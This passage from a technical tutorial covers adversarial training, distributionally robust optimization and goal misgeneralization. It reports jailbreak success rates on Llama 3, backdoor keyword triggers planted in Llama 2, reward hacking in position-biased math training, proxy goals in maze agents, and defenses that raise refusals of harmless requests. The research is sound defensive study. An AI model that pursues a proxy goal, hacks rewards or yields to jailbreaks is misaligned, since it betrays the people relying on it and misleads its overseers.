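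1. Adjust the generator to produce examples on which the predictor has a high loss, with a penalty that grows while $J$ is over the limit.
2. Generate a dataset.
3. Train the predictor on it.

In one experiment, forecasting models trained on two years of electricity data from California were tested on data from other years and from Texas, Queensland and the United Kingdom. In another, small networks trained on one collection of handwritten digits had to classify digits from the US Postal Service.

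| Method | Forecasting error | Accuracy on postal digits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0450 | 60.2% |
| Wasserstein ball | 0.0342 | 65.5% |
| KL ball | 0.0288 | 63.9% |
| Data augmentation without DRO | 0.0271 | 63.1% |
| Wasserstein ball on a generator's internal codes | 0.0230 | 64.1% |
| Generative set | 0.0163 | 71.8% |

The generative set reduced the average forecasting error by 64%. About 40 points of that could come from generated data alone, since ordinary augmentation with a diffusion model achieved that much. The KL ball can't contain inputs absent from training, but it did better in forecasting than the plain Wasserstein ball, so reaching new inputs evidently isn't enough by itself. Wen and Yang suspect that the approximations used for Wasserstein balls include too many unrealistic distributions.

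A generative set can also be too large. Forecasts were best at an intermediate limit on $J$. With a lower limit, the generated data stayed too close to the California records, and with a higher one, the predictor was trained on irrelevant distributions. The diffusion version took about 13 times as long to train as an ordinary model. A version with a simpler generator, a variational autoencoder, took about 3.5 times as long and had nearly the same average error.

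Correct answers were easy to get in these experiments because a generated series of electricity data already contains the value to predict, and a slightly altered digit is usually still the same digit. *3D-Learning* (2026) builds a similar diffusion set for predictors that are judged by the decisions they lead to. Each generated situation must then also include enough information to score the decision.

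Wen and Yang also analyze generators that can't produce the true worst case. If the generator can get within a Wasserstein distance $\Gamma$ of every possible deployment, and the loss rises by at most $L$ per unit of distance, this limitation adds at most $L\Gamma$ to the error in the worst-case loss. But nobody can measure $\Gamma$ for deployments that haven't happened yet. If the company's generator has learned only from English, French and Swahili chats, it is unlikely to write Yoruba. One pretrained on Yoruba might, but a separate judge would have to decide how the assistant should respond.

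### Attacks inside a language model

Text consists of separate tokens, so an adversary can't change it gradually as it can change the brightness of a pixel. Most adversarial training of language models therefore alters the embeddings. Latent adversarial training alters the model's internal activity at a later layer. If $h(x)$ is the activity at that layer and $g$ is the rest of the network, the objective is

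$$\min_{g,\,h} \; \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le r} \ell\big(g(h(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze et al., 2024) argues that later layers represent concepts more compactly, so a small change there might trigger a failure even if nobody has found an input that causes it. For example, in the simplified refusal model used earlier, harmful English requests have a harmfulness score of 10 and harmful Yoruba requests a score of 3. An adversary that lowers the English score to 3 could expose the same failure without any Yoruba text. This would help only if low scores were the main reason for the failure. Also, no input could produce some of the internal states that the adversary creates, so some training may be wasted on them.

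In one experiment, Casper and colleagues trained an image classifier and tested it on 18 kinds of attack that were not in its training. They measured the trade-off between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy on attacked ones. Latent adversarial training improved this trade-off over the starting model by 68% more than training on altered pixels did. Most models trained on altered pixels became less robust to the new attacks. For a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, the latent method's advantage was only about 1%.

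The results also depended on which layer the adversary altered, and Casper and colleagues found no principled way to choose the size of the changes. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a later, targeted version that steers the internal changes toward particular harmful behaviors.

### Attack types missing from training

In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) compared several of these methods on attacks meant to get harmful answers from a model. They argue that altering each prompt slightly leaves a larger gap, because a fixed set of prompts covers little of what people might write. To fill this gap, they use a diffusion language model to generate varied prompts that a harmful answer would be likely to follow. They then train the target model to refuse these prompts while an adversary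 alters the prompts' embeddings.

The table shows how often attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded. The last column gives the share of harmless requests, many of which sound dangerous, that the model still answered.

| Training | Optimized text | Rewrites by another model | Random variations | Diffusion-generated prompts | At least one attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
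| Altered embeddings | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Altered internal activity | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Generated prompts | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| Generated prompts with altered embeddings | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

Training on altered embeddings protected the model well against optimized text, rewrites and random variations, none of which it had trained on. So adversarial training can carry over to new types of attack. But the same model gave harmful answers to 88% of the attacks that used generated prompts. Training on generated prompts alone barely helped against random variations.

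The combined method has by far the lowest rate in the "at least one attack" column. Most of that advantage comes from the generated prompts, the type of attack it trained on. On the three other types in the table, it did about as well as training on altered embeddings alone. Hu and colleagues list translation into low-resource languages among the failures they want to prevent, but they didn't test it.

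Hu and colleagues also prove that the expected loss on real prompts differs from that on generated prompts by at most $2M\varepsilon$, where $M$ is the largest possible loss under attack and $\varepsilon$ is the average total variation distance between real and generated prompts that go with the same harmful response. If a fifth of real harmful requests were in Yoruba and the generator never wrote Yoruba, $\varepsilon$ would be at least 0.2. The bound would then allow a difference of at least $0.4M$, so it could hold even if the model failed on every Yoruba request. The training also doesn't guarantee robustness within a fixed distance of each prompt, because Hu and colleagues limited the number of search steps but not the size of the changes.

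The success of adversarial training also depends on how well the adversary searches for attacks. A model trained on generated prompts that seldom fooled the original model resisted 39% of generated attacks, compared with 78% for an equally helpful model trained on prompts that often fooled the original.

These defenses also make models answer fewer harmless requests. The share answered fell by about 20 points in Llama 3, and the combined method lowered it from 74.8% to 46.4% in Qwen2.5 14B. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) reports fewer unnecessary refusals than other adversarial methods. Its method targets specific refusal features in the model's internal activity, adds harmless instructions to the training data and corrects for excessive refusal when the model is in use.

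### Learning to recognize the attacks

A model can also do well in adversarial training by learning what the attacks look like. Suppose every altered prompt in training contains a harmful request, and every ordinary prompt is harmless. The rule "refuse anything that looks altered" then fits the data as well as "refuse anything harmful". A model that learned the first rule would refuse harmless requests that look altered and answer harmful ones written in an unfamiliar but natural style.

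Hu and colleagues' results partly fit this explanation. Their models resisted strange-looking text and answered more fluent harmful prompts, while refusing many harmless requests. But the models trained on altered embeddings also refused nearly all harmful requests in their plain form, so recognizing strange text can't be the whole explanation.

Casper and colleagues attribute some of the known failures of adversarial training to memorization and reliance on superficial features. They also planted keywords in Llama 2 as hidden triggers that made it produce a fixed nonsense text, then trained it further on clean data. Some versions of adversarial training strengthened the response to the triggers. Casper and colleagues cite a similar 2024 result from Hubinger and colleagues. This might happen if a model learns to tell its real trigger from the adversary's imitations and misbehaves only on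 the real one. But random changes to the model's internal activity sometimes strengthened the response too, so this experiment isn't evidence that the model recognized the attacks.

A better test would apply the same alterations to harmful and harmless requests, including types of alteration absent from the training data. A model that judges the content should refuse only the harmful requests. Adding altered harmless requests with normal answers to the training data would also make the shortcut less useful.

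### What the adversary can build and the judge can score

Every method in this section needs an adversary that can construct the new situation and a training signal that can correctly score the model's behavior in it. Altering embeddings may imitate an unusually worded payment request, but it doesn't produce the error messages of a banking system that nobody has connected yet. An adversary with a simulator could produce those messages. The training signal would then have to reflect whether the client had really approved the payment.

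Like DRO, an adversary that searches for high losses favors mislabeled examples. Suppose an automatic judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless Yoruba requests as requiring refusal, and the adversary picks the worst of 100 harmless requests for each training step. If the errors are independent, at least one of the 100 is mislabeled in $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$ of steps. An assistant that already answers harmless requests has its highest loss on the mislabeled ones, so the adversary will pick a mislabeled request in most training steps, and the assistant will learn to refuse requests that it should answer.

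## Preventing misgeneralized goals

A payment assistant that refuses whatever looks risky makes no mistakes in training if the risky-looking requests are exactly the unauthorized ones. To teach it the difference between risky-looking and unauthorized requests, a developer needs distinguishing cases, which are situations where the proxy goal and the intended goal require different behavior. Researchers have studied how many of these cases are needed, mostly in small video games, where they can control the number exactly.

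### Running past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When they moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still dodging obstacles competently. It had apparently learned to move right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses this example to explain goal misgeneralization.

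Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. Small changes helped less in a maze game, where Langosco and colleagues varied the position of a piece of cheese within a region around one corner. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which the agent itself creates the unfamiliar situation. In the game, an agent earns points for apples and loses them when a monster catches it. Shields earn nothing, but a shield destroys any monster that hits it. An agent trained on 25-step games almost always had monsters around, so collecting shields usually made sense. In 200-step games, it destroyed the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. The reward was correct throughout, and the agent had received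 points for apples but never for shields. Training on 100-step games fixed the problem because they included enough time without monsters.

### How rare is too rare

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, turn these observations into a theory. They call each situation a level, written $\theta$. Let $V(\pi;\theta)$ be the return that policy $\pi$ can expect there under the intended goal, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its regret is the shortfall from the best possible return in the same level:

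$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal, so training there never penalizes pursuing the proxy. In a distinguishing level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy has regret greater than a constant $C$ under the intended goal. A proxy-distinguishing shift occurs when distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment. The shift is worrying when $\alpha$ is near 0 and $\beta$ is near 1.

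Training rarely finds the very best policy, so suppose it may end with any policy whose average return is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best. The first theorem is that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, at least one of these policies pursues the proxy goal throughout deployment. Writing $\Lambda$ for a distribution over levels, this policy satisfies

$$V(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{train}}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{train}}) - \varepsilon, \qquad V(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) < \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) - \beta C$$

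The proof uses a policy that is optimal for the proxy in every level. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in distinguishing levels, so its average training loss is at most $\alpha$. In deployment, it loses more than $C$ in a fraction $\beta$ of levels.

The second theorem replaces the average return with the worst-case regret:

$$\min_\pi \max_{\Lambda} G(\pi;\Lambda)$$

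The maximum runs over every distribution of levels, including those made up entirely of distinguishing ones. Any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum for this objective satisfies

$$V(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) - \varepsilon$$

whatever the deployment distribution. Because the policy can see which level it is in, a single policy can be optimal in all of them, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in deployment too. The share of distinguishing levels in training doesn't enter into the bound.

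For the payment assistant, let a correct decision score 1 and a wrong one 0. In 1% of the training tasks, appearance and authorization disagree, and the tolerance is 0.02. A policy that goes by appearance gets these results:

| Training tasks | Average return | Shortfall | Within tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% distinguishing, equal weights | 0.99 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Same tasks, half the weight on distinguishing ones | 0.50 | 0.50 | No |
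| No distinguishing tasks, any weights | 1.00 | 0 | Yes |

So reweighting can help a lot here, since slightly more than doubling the weight of the distinguishing tasks would push the proxy policy outside the tolerance. If there were no such tasks, the proxy policy would get a perfect score under every weighting, by the same argument as for the two assistants that differed only in Yoruba.

The first theorem shows only that training could end with the proxy policy. The intended policy is also within the tolerance in every row, and which of the two a real network learns depends on factors the theorem does not cover.

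### A mouse in three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory on simulated mice:

- In Cheese in the Corner, the mouse earns a reward for reaching the cheese, which is usually in the top left corner. The proxy is to go to the corner.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the proxy is to go to the dish.
- In Keys and Chests, the mouse collects keys and earns a reward for each chest it opens. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so nearly every key is useful. In distinguishing levels, which have 10 keys and 3 chests, collecting all the keys is a waste of time.

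Ordinary training drew levels from a fixed distribution. The regret-based methods used an adversary that repeats these steps:

1. Draw new levels from the training distribution and estimate the current policy's regret in each.
2. Keep the levels with the highest regret in a buffer.
3. Train the policy on levels from the buffer.
4. In one version, also make random edits to those levels, and keep the edited ones if their estimated regret is high.

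To prevent misgeneralized goals, ordinary training needed about 10% of training levels to be distinguishing levels in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. With fewer distinguishing levels, the mice still did well in ordinary levels. In distinguishing levels of the two cheese mazes, they reached the corner or the dish, so they had kept their skills but pursued the wrong goal.

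In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method succeeded when 1% of levels were distinguishing levels, and some succeeded with fewer. The strongest version, which combined editing with an exact calculation of regret, was robust in all three mazes at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 1 level in 100,000.

A developer couldn't simply apply the 1% and 10% thresholds to another system. In Cheese on a Dish, the network's input marked the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once, which made the proxy easier to learn. When the input marked each once, all the methods, including ordinary training, coped fairly well even with very few distinguishing levels. Longer training also helped a little. With 0.1% distinguishing levels, ordinary training gradually stopped misgeneralizing as it continued past the usual 200 million steps, but with smaller shares it still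 did worse than most of the regret-based methods after 1.5 billion steps.

In Keys and Chests, one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training. The best possible return in a level is normally unknown, so the usual estimate of regret is the highest return the agent has achieved there minus its current return. With only three chests, the agent seldom scores well by chance, so the estimate was too low in the levels that mattered. The same could happen to a payment assistant that has never handled a forged approval correctly. Its best and current scores on that task are both 0, so its estimated regret is also 0 and the adversary selects other tasks.

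*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the opposite error, in which the estimate is high because the agent did badly by chance, and training then concentrates on tasks from which it can learn little. Researchers are actively working on better estimates, for example in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026).

### Replaying levels and editing them

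Without the editing step, the adversary only reweights levels drawn from the training distribution, changing how often the agent meets each one. If distinguishing levels are rare, few reach the adversary's buffer, and if $\alpha$ is 0, none do.

The edits in the main experiments were a limited form of data augmentation. They could add a wall or move the mouse, but they never turned a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. They could make many variations of a single level with the cheese away from the corner, which explains how the method worked even when such levels were a small share of the training data. But it needed at least one such level to start from.

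Abdel Sadek and colleagues then allowed edits that could move the cheese anywhere. With these edits, the method prevented goal misgeneralization even when $\alpha$ was 0, using either the ordinary estimate of regret or the exact one. The adversary didn't need information identifying the corner as a proxy, but someone did have to write an edit that moves the cheese, and the set of possible edits limits which proxies the search can expose.

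The equivalent edit for a bank would delete the client's approval from the records and leave the rest of the task unchanged. The payment would still look routine but would now be unauthorized. The edit also reverses the correct decision, so the simulator has to update the reward too. The maze program does this automatically because it gives the reward wherever the cheese is.

### Return, regret and loss

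It may seem simpler to train for the level with the lowest return, and leave out the comparison with the best possible one. The trouble is that some levels are impossible. Consider three levels of Cheese in the Corner, ignoring the time it takes to reach the cheese:

| Policy | Cheese in the corner | Cheese elsewhere | Cheese behind walls | Lowest return | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
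| Go to the cheese | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both policies have a lowest return of 0 because no mouse can reach cheese behind walls, so worst-case return can't distinguish them. Regret is 0 in the impossible level because no policy could do better there, so comparing worst-case regret identifies the right policy. Similarly, if the best possible return in a very hard level is 0.3, maximizing worst-case return doesn't reward a policy for doing better than 0.3 in any other level.

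In the experiments, about 18% of ordinary levels were unsolvable, but for most training distributions, an adversary that looked for levels with low returns filled about 80% of its buffer with unsolvable ones. The resulting policies did badly even when the cheese was in the corner, perhaps partly because an agent that never gets a reward has nothing to learn from.

Loss-based DRO has the same weakness, because a high loss plays the role of a low return. Suppose one group of the company's examples contains complaints on which annotators split evenly, so no model can achieve an expected loss below 0.69 on that group. A second group contains distinguishing payment tasks, on which the loss can reach 0.

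| Model | Loss on disputed complaints | Loss on distinguishing payments | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on approval | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Relies partly on appearance | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

Group DRO prefers the model in the second row, although that model gives the right payment decision a probability of only 52%. It has no reason to reduce any group's loss that is already below 0.69. Subtracting each group's lowest possible loss removes the problem:

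$$\min_f \max_g \Big\{ R_g(f) - \min_{f'} R_g(f') \Big\}$$

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) proposes minimax regret for ordinary supervised learning. In its example with two distributions, the DRO solution has a worst-case regret of 0.21, compared with 0.03 for the minimax-regret solution. Neither solution is better under every distribution, and DRO may be the better choice when the harm comes from high absolute loss. If all groups have the same lowest possible loss, the two objectives rank models identically. Otherwise, to use minimax regret, the developer has to estimate the lowest possible loss for each group, for example by training a separate model on each one.

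The word "regret" can be confusing here. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) uses "excess risk" for what remains after the subtraction, to avoid confusion with the "regret" of online learning. Zang, Dong and colleagues (2026) use the online-learning sense in *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training*. Their method trains on whichever data source has the highest recent loss, with a bonus for sources it hasn't sampled lately. They measure how far the worst source's loss stays above that of the best minimax model over the course of training, but they don't subtract each source's own minimum. The method improved results on the worst source with almost no extra computation, but a source with disputed labels could still receive most of the training, as it could under ordinary group DRO.

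### What the guarantee assumes

The regret theorem is strong because it holds for any proxy goal, including one that nobody has thought of. It also makes several demands that are easier to meet in a maze than in a bank:

- The deployment situations have to be among those the adversary can choose from. A tool that the simulator can't imitate is outside the guarantee.
- The developer has to be able to train in distinguishing cases after finding them. Logs of past payments, for instance, may not show what would have happened if the bank had declined.
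- The reward has to be correct in those cases, even though they are rare and people may not have thought about them much.
- The adversary has to come close to finding the highest regret, and training has to come close to minimizing it. The bound gets worse in proportion to the adversary's error.
- The policy has to be able to tell which situation it is in.

A correct reward is probably the hardest requirement to meet. Suppose 60% of the distinguishing payment tasks are labeled wrongly because annotators also judged by appearance. On these tasks as a whole, the proxy policy scores 0.6 and the intended policy 0.4, so any extra weight on them trains the assistant toward the proxy. Baines and colleagues' shipping experiment showed that even a few such errors can be enough, since examples that rewarded profit over the charter made up only 2% of the data.

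An evaluator's approval can also become a proxy for the intended goal. Friedl and colleagues prove that an agent trained on a fallible evaluator's feedback may learn to predict what the evaluator will approve instead of to be honest. This can happen even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, since honesty and approval then coincide in every training case. To separate the two, the developer would need cases in which the evaluator is wrong, and someone who knows that it is.

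The last requirement fails if, for example, forged approvals look exactly like genuine ones. No assistant can then be right about both. One that pays half the time has a regret of 0.5 in each case, and no policy has a lower worst-case regret. For such situations, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker bound, which adds the lowest regret any policy could achieve to the permitted shortfall. Here that minimum is 0.5, so the bound guarantees very little.

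### What decides when the data don't

If no training case distinguishes between two goals, something other than the reward determines which one the model learns. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, created this situation by using reinforcement learning to train language models on 1,266 multiple-choice math problems whose correct answer was always option A. Every reward was correct, but a model earned the same reward for solving the problem as for simply choosing A.

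After the biased training, Llama 3.1 8B chose A 94% of the time on a test with shuffled options, compared with 26% without that training. It got 31% of the answers right, compared with 82%. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems instead of defaulting to A. Qwen2.5 3B often reached the right answer in its reasoning but then selected a wrong option. An automatic judge found this mismatch in 66% of its responses, so the model could evidently still do much of the math.

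Mishra and colleagues then continued training on shuffled answer options, distinguishing cases that a few lines of code can produce. Some models recovered almost completely, but others didn't. In two of the three runs with Qwen2.5 1.5B, the model still chose A on about 84% of 50 questions from other subjects. That test is small, but it suggests that distinguishing cases added late may correct a misgeneralized goal in the training domain but not elsewhere.

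Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) give a more extreme demonstration in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They prefixed simple multiple-choice science questions with either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", then fine-tuned a small Gemma model to imitate two characters. Alice answers questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B, and Bob does the reverse. The fine-tuned model responded as each character about half the time.

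Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for correct answers on questions labeled A only. The model became Alice nearly every time. Its accuracy on A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, and its accuracy on the same questions labeled B fell from 0.40 to zero. Training on B instead had the opposite effect. Since the questions were the same, the model hadn't lost the ability to answer them.

The researchers had built this behavior in, so the experiment shows that such a failure is possible, not that it is common. It also suggests a mechanism. Suppose a model behaves like a mixture of fixed policies $\pi_i$ with weights $w_i$, which are a softmax of adjustable scores $\eta_i$. If $r_i$ is the average training reward of policy $i$ and $\bar r = \sum_j w_j r_j$ is that of the mixture, reinforcement learning changes the scores at the rate

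$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the weight on every policy with less than the highest reward eventually falls toward zero. They also prove that if two policies tie for the highest reward, the one that started with more weight increases its lead for as long as training continues. For example, a model might start out 50% likely to follow the proxy goal, 30% likely to follow the intended goal and 20% likely to do something useless. If no training cases distinguish the two goals, they earn the same reward, but training that removes the useless behavior also raises the odds in favor of the proxy above the initial 5 to 3.

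Keeping the training data up to date doesn't necessarily help. In another version, the labels were years, and the built-in policies answered questions up to a cutoff year and refused later ones. Training on 2025 questions and then on 2026 questions raised accuracy for each year in turn, but accuracy on questions labeled 2027 stayed at zero.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find an object of a certain color and shape in a maze, then trained most of them on another object. They then gave each agent a choice between two objects in 276 different pairs, most of which it had never seen. Nothing in training determined these choices, but they were surprisingly consistent. A single score per object predicted which one an agent would prefer in about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores, excluding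 near-ties.

Shape usually mattered more than color, and a cross mattered most. An agent trained on a red cross preferred other crosses to other red objects, but one trained on a red diamond mostly preferred red objects. Langosco and colleagues had earlier found a preference for color in a different maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. So a developer can't assume that a network will always favor shape.

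Agents also kept the goals they learned early in training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue things and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger and it hardly learned the new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more and crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

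Brown and Young predict these preferences with a simple formula. Let $\phi$ be a list of 1s and 0s that marks an object's color and shape, and let the matrix $S$ describe how readily agents learn each feature. For an agent that starts with no preferences, training on object $\phi$ gives another object $\phi'$ a value proportional to

$$\frac{\phi' \cdot SS^{\top}\phi}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi \rVert^2}$$

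If shape had a strength of 2 and color a strength of 1, training on a red cross would give a blue cross 80% of the red cross's value and a red diamond 20%. With strengths fitted to all 298 agents in a larger set, the method correctly identified the preferred object in 88% of clear-cut comparisons, compared with 77% for a version that used only the last stage of training. Ignoring the order of the stages lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the order explains little overall, though it matters for particular agents.

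These agents were small image networks in one kind of maze, and each was trained only once. It is still unknown whether a language model's early training shapes its later goals in a similar way. A developer with a good forecast would know which goal to expect, but would still need different training to change it.

### What each method needs

The methods in earlier sections can all work against a proxy goal, but they have different requirements. The table applies them to the assistant that might judge a payment by how it looks instead of whether it was authorized.

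| Method | What it needs | For the payment assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Distinguishing cases in the data, with correct responses, and some way to give them more weight | Existing records of routine-looking requests without approval |
| Data augmentation | Someone who can produce such cases and the right responses to them | Copies of approved requests with the approval removed and the decision changed |
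| Invariance across environments | Environments in which the proxy works better or worse | Banks that differ in how often risky-looking payments have approval |
| Consistency training | A known irrelevant difference, and one version that the model already handles well | The same decision whether the wording is calm or alarming |
| Adversarial training | A search that can construct such cases and a reward that scores them correctly | A simulator that can alter both requests and records, and keeps track of the client's real wishes |

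Reweighting is the easiest of these options if the training data already includes tasks that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy. It may not need labels showing which ones they are, because an assistant that follows the proxy has a high loss on exactly those tasks. But group DRO needs groups that keep these tasks together, which grouping by language probably wouldn't do.

Invariance methods can use weaker evidence. Suppose going by appearance is wrong in 5% of tasks at one bank and 20% at another, while going by the approval records is wrong in 15% at both because the records are hard to read. With equal amounts of data from each bank, ordinary training selects appearance, since its average error is 12.5% rather than 15%. A large enough penalty on the difference between the banks selects the approval records instead. Group DRO does too, because their worst error is 15%, compared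 with 20% for appearance. Both methods still need distinguishing cases, which here are the tasks where appearance and approval disagree. If neither bank had any, the proxy would make no errors and would pass every invariance test.

Augmentation and adversarial training can start without any examples that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy, but they rely more on people's understanding of the task. For augmentation, someone has to suspect that appearance might serve as a proxy, or vary enough details to include the right one. A regret-based search doesn't require that suspicion, but its edits must be broad enough to include the relevant change.

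Giving new distinguishing tasks extra weight can make up for their small number. If experts write 10 such tasks and the company adds them to 10,000 others, they make up about 0.1% of the data, far below a tolerance of 2%, so ordinary training could still end with the proxy policy. Giving the 10 tasks half the total weight rules that policy out. But the effective sample size is then only about 40, and a large network could memorize the 10 tasks and rely on appearance everywhere else. This would be much harder with a hundred varied tasks.

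Each set of distinguishing cases also rules out only the proxies that fail on it. After training on records with the approval deleted, the assistant might learn to pay whenever the approval field isn't empty. That rule gives the right answer in every task the company has written so far, but it would lead the assistant to accept a forged approval. The regret guarantee covers this second proxy too, provided that the simulator can produce forgeries and the assistant has some way to detect them.
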